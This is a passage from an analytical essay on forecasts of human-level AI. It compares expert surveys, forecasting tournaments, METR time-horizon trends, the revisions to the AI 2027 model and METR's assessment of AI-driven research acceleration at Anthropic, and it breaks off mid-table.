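He gave two main reasons. The first was strong evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI. The second was that he had watched AI's work in mathematics go from arithmetic errors to a Millennium Prize problem in three years, and concluded that AI research was similar work. Researchers can measure whether a new method trains a better model, much as they can check a proof, and many advances come from combining known ideas. Patel cites Douglas's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

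He still thinks models can't learn on the job and are worse than people at almost everything, but he has changed his mind about who will solve the problem of learning on the job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the "AI 2027" scenario, had already argued to him in June 2025 that once AI could do the coding, research would speed up so much that problems which seemed likely to last until 2032 would be solved within the same year.

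So Patel's new forecast is no evidence that the obstacle has fallen, because he still treats it as real but expects the wait to be short. He imagines AI researchers compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one. In the invented example of five obstacles in series that each take four years, a sixfold speed-up would cut the wait from 20 years to a little over three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the people who shortened their forecasts that month should have done so earlier, but had ignored what the companies were already reporting.

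Others doubt that faster research would clear the remaining obstacles. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects superhuman engineering within a few years, which would make experiments much easier but would not make models "dramatically different in nature". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that an AI that excels at AI research might still lack data from other fields. If learning a profession requires years of practice in real workplaces, faster AI research won't provide that practice.

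### How many separate solutions?

Two methods produced most of the progress on the five obstacles that fell. Training on huge amounts of text solved most of the problem of common sense. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check then brought multi-step reasoning, abstract puzzles, mathematics and long software tasks within reach. Developers had refined this second method on high-school mathematics and simple programs, and it proved useful for a much wider range of tasks.

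The timing also suggests a shared solution. Those last four obstacles fell between September 2024 and November 2026. If each had needed its own solution, and solutions had come four years apart on average, the chance of four or more falling in that time would be about 0.2%. This figure is rough because it depends on how one counts the obstacles.

Learning from text did have to come before reinforcement learning, though. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads a model to right answers, so it works only if the model sometimes finds one. On a hard problem, a model that had not first learned from a great deal of text would almost never do so. This fits LeCun's image of successive mountains, but with two mountains where the critics' lists suggested five. Much of the progress also came from better data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and network designs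 from 2019 to 2026 and found that changes in the data explained more of the improvement in the initial training on text than changes in design did.

The three remaining obstacles may also share a solution, since a machine that learned from experience as efficiently as a person would make progress on all of them. But if LeCun is right that understanding the physical world requires a different kind of model, they need at least two solutions.

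All eight obstacles were visible in 2018. Marcus's paper covered several of them, and researchers had described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. But nobody foresaw the order of progress. Few people would have guessed, for example, that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could edit videos for a podcast.

Work that no program can check, such as deciding which question is worth asking or whether an essay is good, is the best candidate for an obstacle that emerged late. People always knew that such work was hard to judge, but it became a separate obstacle only when reinforcement learning made AI much better at the work that programs can check.

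## 2016 to 2026: surveys and forecasting tournaments checked against events

Hardly anyone expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems by 2026. Expectations are well documented because AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, and other organizations have run forecasting tournaments. Many of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked against events. Most of the AGI forecasts can't be checked yet, so the shorter-range ones are the best available test of the forecasters' accuracy.

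### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts and its collaborators wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences. They drew on NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and expanded to six publication venues in 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

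About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Some bias could remain, because people with strong opinions about the future of AI may be more likely to answer, whichever group they belong to.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents for the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It gave the others fixed dates, such as ten and twenty years ahead, and asked for a probability for each. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so they should agree, but people given fixed dates tend to put HLMI later. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can move a forecast by 10 to 15 years without any change in the definition. AI Impacts combined the answers to both versions, so its headline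 date is partly a compromise between them.

AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years when the average curve reaches 50%. Extreme answers strongly affect an average. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% but the median is 20%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data using medians. He also merged the questions on HLMI and full automation of labor, because he found that people quoted the HLMI date far more often than the much later date for labor. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These figures come from the same respondents as the Claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047", and would surprise someone who had read only that claim.

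### The thirteen-year drop

The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, during what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months" between the two surveys. Before then, many respondents had probably never used a program that could answer questions on almost any subject.

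The larger set of venues may also have contributed, because it brought in researchers from other parts of the field. Estimates from small samples can also shift a lot by chance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The 2023 sample was far larger, and its date for full automation of labor also moved 48 years earlier, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

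The thirteen-year shift in the median also makes the change in opinion seem bigger than it was, because modest changes in probability move the median a long way where the curve is nearly flat. If the 2022 curve rose by one to two percentage points a year between 2047 and 2060, it gave HLMI a 24% to 37% chance by 2047, compared with 50% in the 2023 survey. That rise of 13 to 26 points is substantial, but it doesn't mean that the typical researcher had come to expect HLMI thirteen years sooner.

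### How the milestones turned out

The surveys also asked about narrower achievements, and those forecasts can be checked. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones from the 2016 survey and judged that the experts had got the overall pace "just right", although most of the milestones were not yet due.

The overall result was good, but individual forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, and it was doing so by the end of 2022. They expected it to beat people at the video game Angry Birds by about 2019 and to fold laundry by about 2022, and it had done neither when Asterisk checked. Forecasters whose early and late misses cancel out judge the field's speed reasonably well but are poor at judging which problems are hard.

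By 2019, respondents already expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. But forecasts for mathematics were still far too late in December 2024, when AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. AI Impacts released the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. AI solved one in 2026, less than two years after the survey.

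Small groups of forecasters were closer. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Their question is also stricter, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. Publication can take years, so even a perfect forecast would be later than the date of the proof.

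### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 people on threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts in one of the subjects. They made forecasts, debated them, and could then revise them. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

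Four of those questions were about AI test scores. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI achieved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
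| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The strength of this evidence in the experts' favor depends on how independent the four results were. If they were fully independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to 0.2% and the superforecasters' to 0.003%, which would favor the experts by 65 to 1. But the same advance in language models lay behind all four. If that meant either all four would happen or none would, only the least expected result would count, and it favors the experts by less than 4 to 1.

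Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

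The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So their slow forecasts for AI probably came from something specific to AI rather than from general pessimism about technology.

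Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions did not predict people's views on long-term risks. Most of those questions had nothing to do with AI, though people often cite the result as a reason not to trust one side's long-range forecasts over the other's. One AGI question, to be settled in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

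### The LEAP panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month to track how their opinions change and how accurate their forecasts are. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Not all of the experts build AI. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

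In that second wave, in August and September 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts put it at 60% by 2040. That is consistent with this happening in 2026, so the forecast was not wrong in the way the 2054 median was, but it was still far from a prediction that it would happen within about a year.

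Several LEAP questions ask panelists to predict what the panel itself will think, and readers can easily misunderstand the answers. *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds cures for cancer. The institute corrected this description after a reader pointed out that the question had asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

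In the spring 2026 AGI question, AGI likewise counts as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every occupation that is not mainly physical, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as a person. This standard is far more demanding than doing most cognitive work at human level.

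Forecasting Research reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median was around 2057.

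Panelists in the same survey also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the best score was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a score of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured by publication dates, the best score roughly doubled in under three weeks, which panelists had expected to take about eight months.

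By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. Their median date for the AGI question was 2047, three years before the experts'. Since 2025, they had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. They were badly wrong about AI in 2022 but seem to have learned from it.

### Todd's comparison of forecasts and outcomes

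Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened since early 2025.

| Question | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
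| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Todd had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He expected a wider gap between solving hard problems that have known answers and having new ideas.

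Todd identifies two mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. When a test is new, a rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points will expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

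He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders usually overestimated it slightly. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd and most of the others correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* treats such effects as a separate question from AI's abilities. He compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that he expects its abilities to grow faster than people put them to use. For example, he expected city-by-city regulation to slow driverless taxi companies.

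Todd was assessing his own work and chose which forecasts to discuss, although he included his failures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a separate check with a less lopsided result. It covers forecasts for the end of 2025 made around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model.

| Test | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
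| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On FrontierMath, this group correctly expected about 40% by the end of 2025, while most of the LEAP panel, months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. People who volunteer to forecast AI benchmarks probably follow them closely, and many economists and policy researchers don't. The slow forecasts were not inevitable, since people who knew the tests well could often predict the results a year ahead.

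Even well-informed people tend to be too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would include the right answer. One question was how AI would rank in a programming contest, and anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%". The readers gave such narrow and conflicting ranges that no result could have made more than half of them right. He found similar overconfidence on every question.

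### What company leaders predicted

Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too fast, even though several of their best-known forecasts failed. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger marks all three forecasts as missed.

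Musk's forecast was clearly wrong. Whether Altman's was right depends on what it means to join the workforce. Programmers were already giving tasks to agents in 2025, but few employers treated an agent as a member of staff. Amodei's forecast was the most precise of the three, and its deadline passed long before most of the world's programmers had handed over that much of their work to AI.

Only five forecasts in the ledger had been settled by September 2026, including Hinton's on radiology. The ledger covers "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be extreme. The only correct one was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

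Todd suggests treating a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. The leaders' dates are then unreliable over a single year, but a twelve-month delay matters little to someone deciding whether to expect AGI in 2030 or 2050. The superforecasters' error on mathematics was many times larger. Still, applying the same rule to the leaders' AGI forecasts would be rash. They may be good at predicting what their next models will do because they have seen early versions, but that advantage fades for anything several years away. They also need to attract investors and staff, which could bias their forecasts.

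Their employees have similar expectations. The survey *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Part of this gap may reflect different jobs, since Anthropic employs many programmers. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a task by at least three-quarters.

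*2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected one or more companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had created AGI. A company's announcement would be enough to confirm this forecast, without any test of what its system can do.

### From benchmarks to AGI

If forecasters predicted that AI would reach benchmarks later than it did, their dates for AGI may be too late as well. The same people made both kinds of forecast, often from the same general sense of how fast AI improves. If that sense was wrong for mathematics and programming, there is reason to doubt it for everything else.

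However, scaling the HLMI forecast by the same error gives an absurd result. In December 2024 researchers expected a mathematical result to take almost thirty years, and it took less than two, so progress was about sixteen times as fast as they expected. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was then about 22 years away. Dividing that by sixteen gives HLMI in the spring of 2026, and it did not arrive.

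The two dates were also inconsistent from the beginning. HLMI has to do every task, including mathematics, so it cannot come before AI can solve a problem of Millennium Prize standing. Yet researchers put HLMI at 2047 in one survey and the mathematics at 2054 in the next. They seem to have expected such problems to be among the last AI would solve. But AI solved them while it still couldn't learn a job from experience, so great mathematics probably requires less general ability than they believed.

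Benchmarks are also an unusual sample of cognitive work. Most have answers that a program can check, which suits reinforcement learning, and companies compete on the scores. AI systems could therefore improve faster than expected on benchmarks without doing so on work that is hard to check.

The errors fit this explanation, because they shrink as the questions move from test scores toward the wider economy. On FrontierMath, AI scored about three times what Todd had forecast, and he was more optimistic than most. The use of AI at work and the companies' revenue exceeded the typical forecast by smaller margins, and GDP and employment were about what people expected. But slow adoption would produce the same pattern even if AI were very close to AGI.

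An older set of results is ambiguous in the same way. Open Philanthropy scored forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in other measures, including computing power and the number of research papers. Benchmarks may exaggerate progress, or researchers may have been getting more ability out of each unit of computing power, which would be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

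A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI is improving unusually fast at all cognitive work. If it is, the forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and if it isn't, a 20% chance. The overall forecast is 30%. Benchmark scores then far exceed expectations, which the forecaster thinks was 90% likely if the fast progress is general. If such scores were 45% likely without general progress, because benchmarks are easy to train for, the forecast rises to only 36%. If they were just 10% likely without it, the forecast rises to 50%.

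The benchmark record therefore justifies moving AGI dates earlier, but by much less than the error in the benchmark forecasts. Success on longer tasks is better evidence than higher scores on short ones, because longer tasks require planning and recovering from mistakes. Forecasters also expected progress on longer tasks to come later than it did.

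## 2025 to December 2026: extrapolating trends, and the speed-up of AI research

No test score corresponds to AGI, and a test stops being informative once AI gets nearly every answer right. The evaluation group METR instead tracks how AI's time horizon grows, using a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### From one hour to 27

METR measures how long people with relevant expertise take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

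Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and that its odds of success double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 (67%) on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on two-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, though the AI itself may work for only a few minutes.

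In March 2025 the best public model had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the change, estimated that horizons were now growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the same doubling time in November. By then public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

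### One trend, two doubling times

If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every d months, it will take d × log₂(H/27) months to reach H hours. A working month (about 167 hours) is about 2.6 doublings away, and a working year (about 2,000 hours) is about 6.2.

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | June 2028 |
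| One working year | October 2028 | July 2030 |

The choice of doubling time moves the second date by almost two years, so a forecaster has to decide whether the recent pace will last. One reason it might not is that companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning in 2024, and they can't keep increasing its share of their computing power at that rate once it makes up most of their training. *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

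Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, including time horizons. Two straight lines with a break between them fitted the data best, and reasoning models seemed to cause the break. This looks like a one-time increase in the rate of progress from a change of method, which gives no reason to expect the rate to keep rising.

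### What a time horizon leaves out

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including for tasks that some or all people had failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error is about 1.2 doublings, so at the faster rate it would move the dates in the table by only four months.

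ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people METR timed on the longer tasks were more skilled. If they were, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it is.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated some of the early growth. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the effect probably matters less for growth since then.

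The kind of task measured is a more serious limit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many of the world's knowledge workers, although it measures mostly software tasks. METR's November update included some work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

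### The model behind *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI fully automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. One of the forecasting models behind it extrapolated METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that could match a leading company's best programmers, work 30 times as fast and run in many copies.

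The model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that would double in 4.5 months. In one version, every later doubling also took 4.5 months, while in another each took 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave these versions roughly equal weight but disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years.

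| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Months if doublings take equally long | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 working months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 working years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 working years | 235 | 45 |

These figures leave out two further adjustments in the model, one for AI speeding up research and one for the time needed to make the coder cheap.

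The last row comes from a criticism of the model. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym went through the code and noticed that when each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today. Another reader had changed the starting horizon in the full simulation to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

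The AI Futures Project had a reason to expect faster growth eventually. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, so a chart of horizons must at some point curve upward without limit. But this says nothing about when the curve will start. The figure of 10% was a guess, and the model treated it as certain. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. By July his median date for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. (He meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than AGI as defined here.)

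### The most likely year and the median

The team saw 2027 as roughly the most likely year for superintelligence, but news reports often treated it as the date by which the team thought superintelligence was as likely as not. None of the forecasters had a median of 2027, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

The scenario had to be set in a particular year, and its title gave that year without any probabilities. Press reports could then describe the team's later medians as a retreat from 2027. In December 2025, Lifland's median for full automation of coding was mid-2032. His median had moved by about two years, although comparing it with the scenario's title suggests a delay of five. The team published a clarification in January 2026.

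### The slower model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model and uses two milestones to divide progress into stages. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. To get from the first to the second, AI needs better "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments.

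With Lifland's median settings, the new model dated the superhuman coder to December 2031. The old one had given January 2027 if doublings get shorter and September 2028 if they don't. New estimates of the inputs, such as the growth of time horizons, explained about one of the five years between January 2027 and December 2031. Two more came from a smaller speed-up of research before AI can do all the coding. The old model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and it also had a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added another year, and the computing power that experiments require added the last.

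So the forecast moved by years mostly because the team corrected its own reasoning, which is worth remembering when the same team's forecasts move the other way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, felt the model was too slow, but he decided his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later.

The forecasts were highly uncertain. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

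### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, so its predicted pace can be compared with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the forecast, estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. With data through July, they raised the estimate to about 75%.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the original model's central forecast, but at only 66% of the pace in the team's published curve, which contained an error.

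If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the path from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than through 2027. Progress has been slower overall than the scenario predicted, but the grades cover only the scenario's early part. The 2025 data could hardly test its boldest claim, that progress accelerates once AI takes over research.

### Two moves toward earlier dates

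In the spring, the forecasts moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to coding agents improving faster than expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

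By August the team had two more ways to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work u times as fast with AI, the gain is u − 1. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

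The date depends heavily on the starting value. Anthropic's staff had reported an average speed-up of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A starting value of 1.1 gives October 2029.

Kokotajlo's estimates gave similar dates under all three methods, which encouraged the team. But he had chosen many of the inputs by judgment, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced those inputs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

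| Published | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 (two models); 2030 (Lifland) | First version |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo); mid-2032 (Lifland) | Corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo); January 2029 (Halstead); January 2030 (Lifland) | New methods and data |
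| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all the authors) | METR's study of Anthropic |

The November change is larger than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. Even Kokotajlo had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Since August, the forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

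### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study that changed the team's mind, came out on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the design. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

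The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had contributed to the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

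The acceleration is better established than its cause, but neither is certain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A few powerful models could also produce a jump that looks like a faster trend. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because the benchmark evidence rested largely on one model, Anthropic's Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could still explain the results of the public models, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted a jump at Mythos together with a steeper trend and found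 that the data matched a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On that reading, progress is still accelerating, but by less than it would seem without allowing for the jump.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the report and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published evidence consists mostly of benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't establish that AI is improving twice as fast at work that is hard to check.

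In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. (If the total speed-up is 1.9, the gain is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7.) This put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

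The team then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
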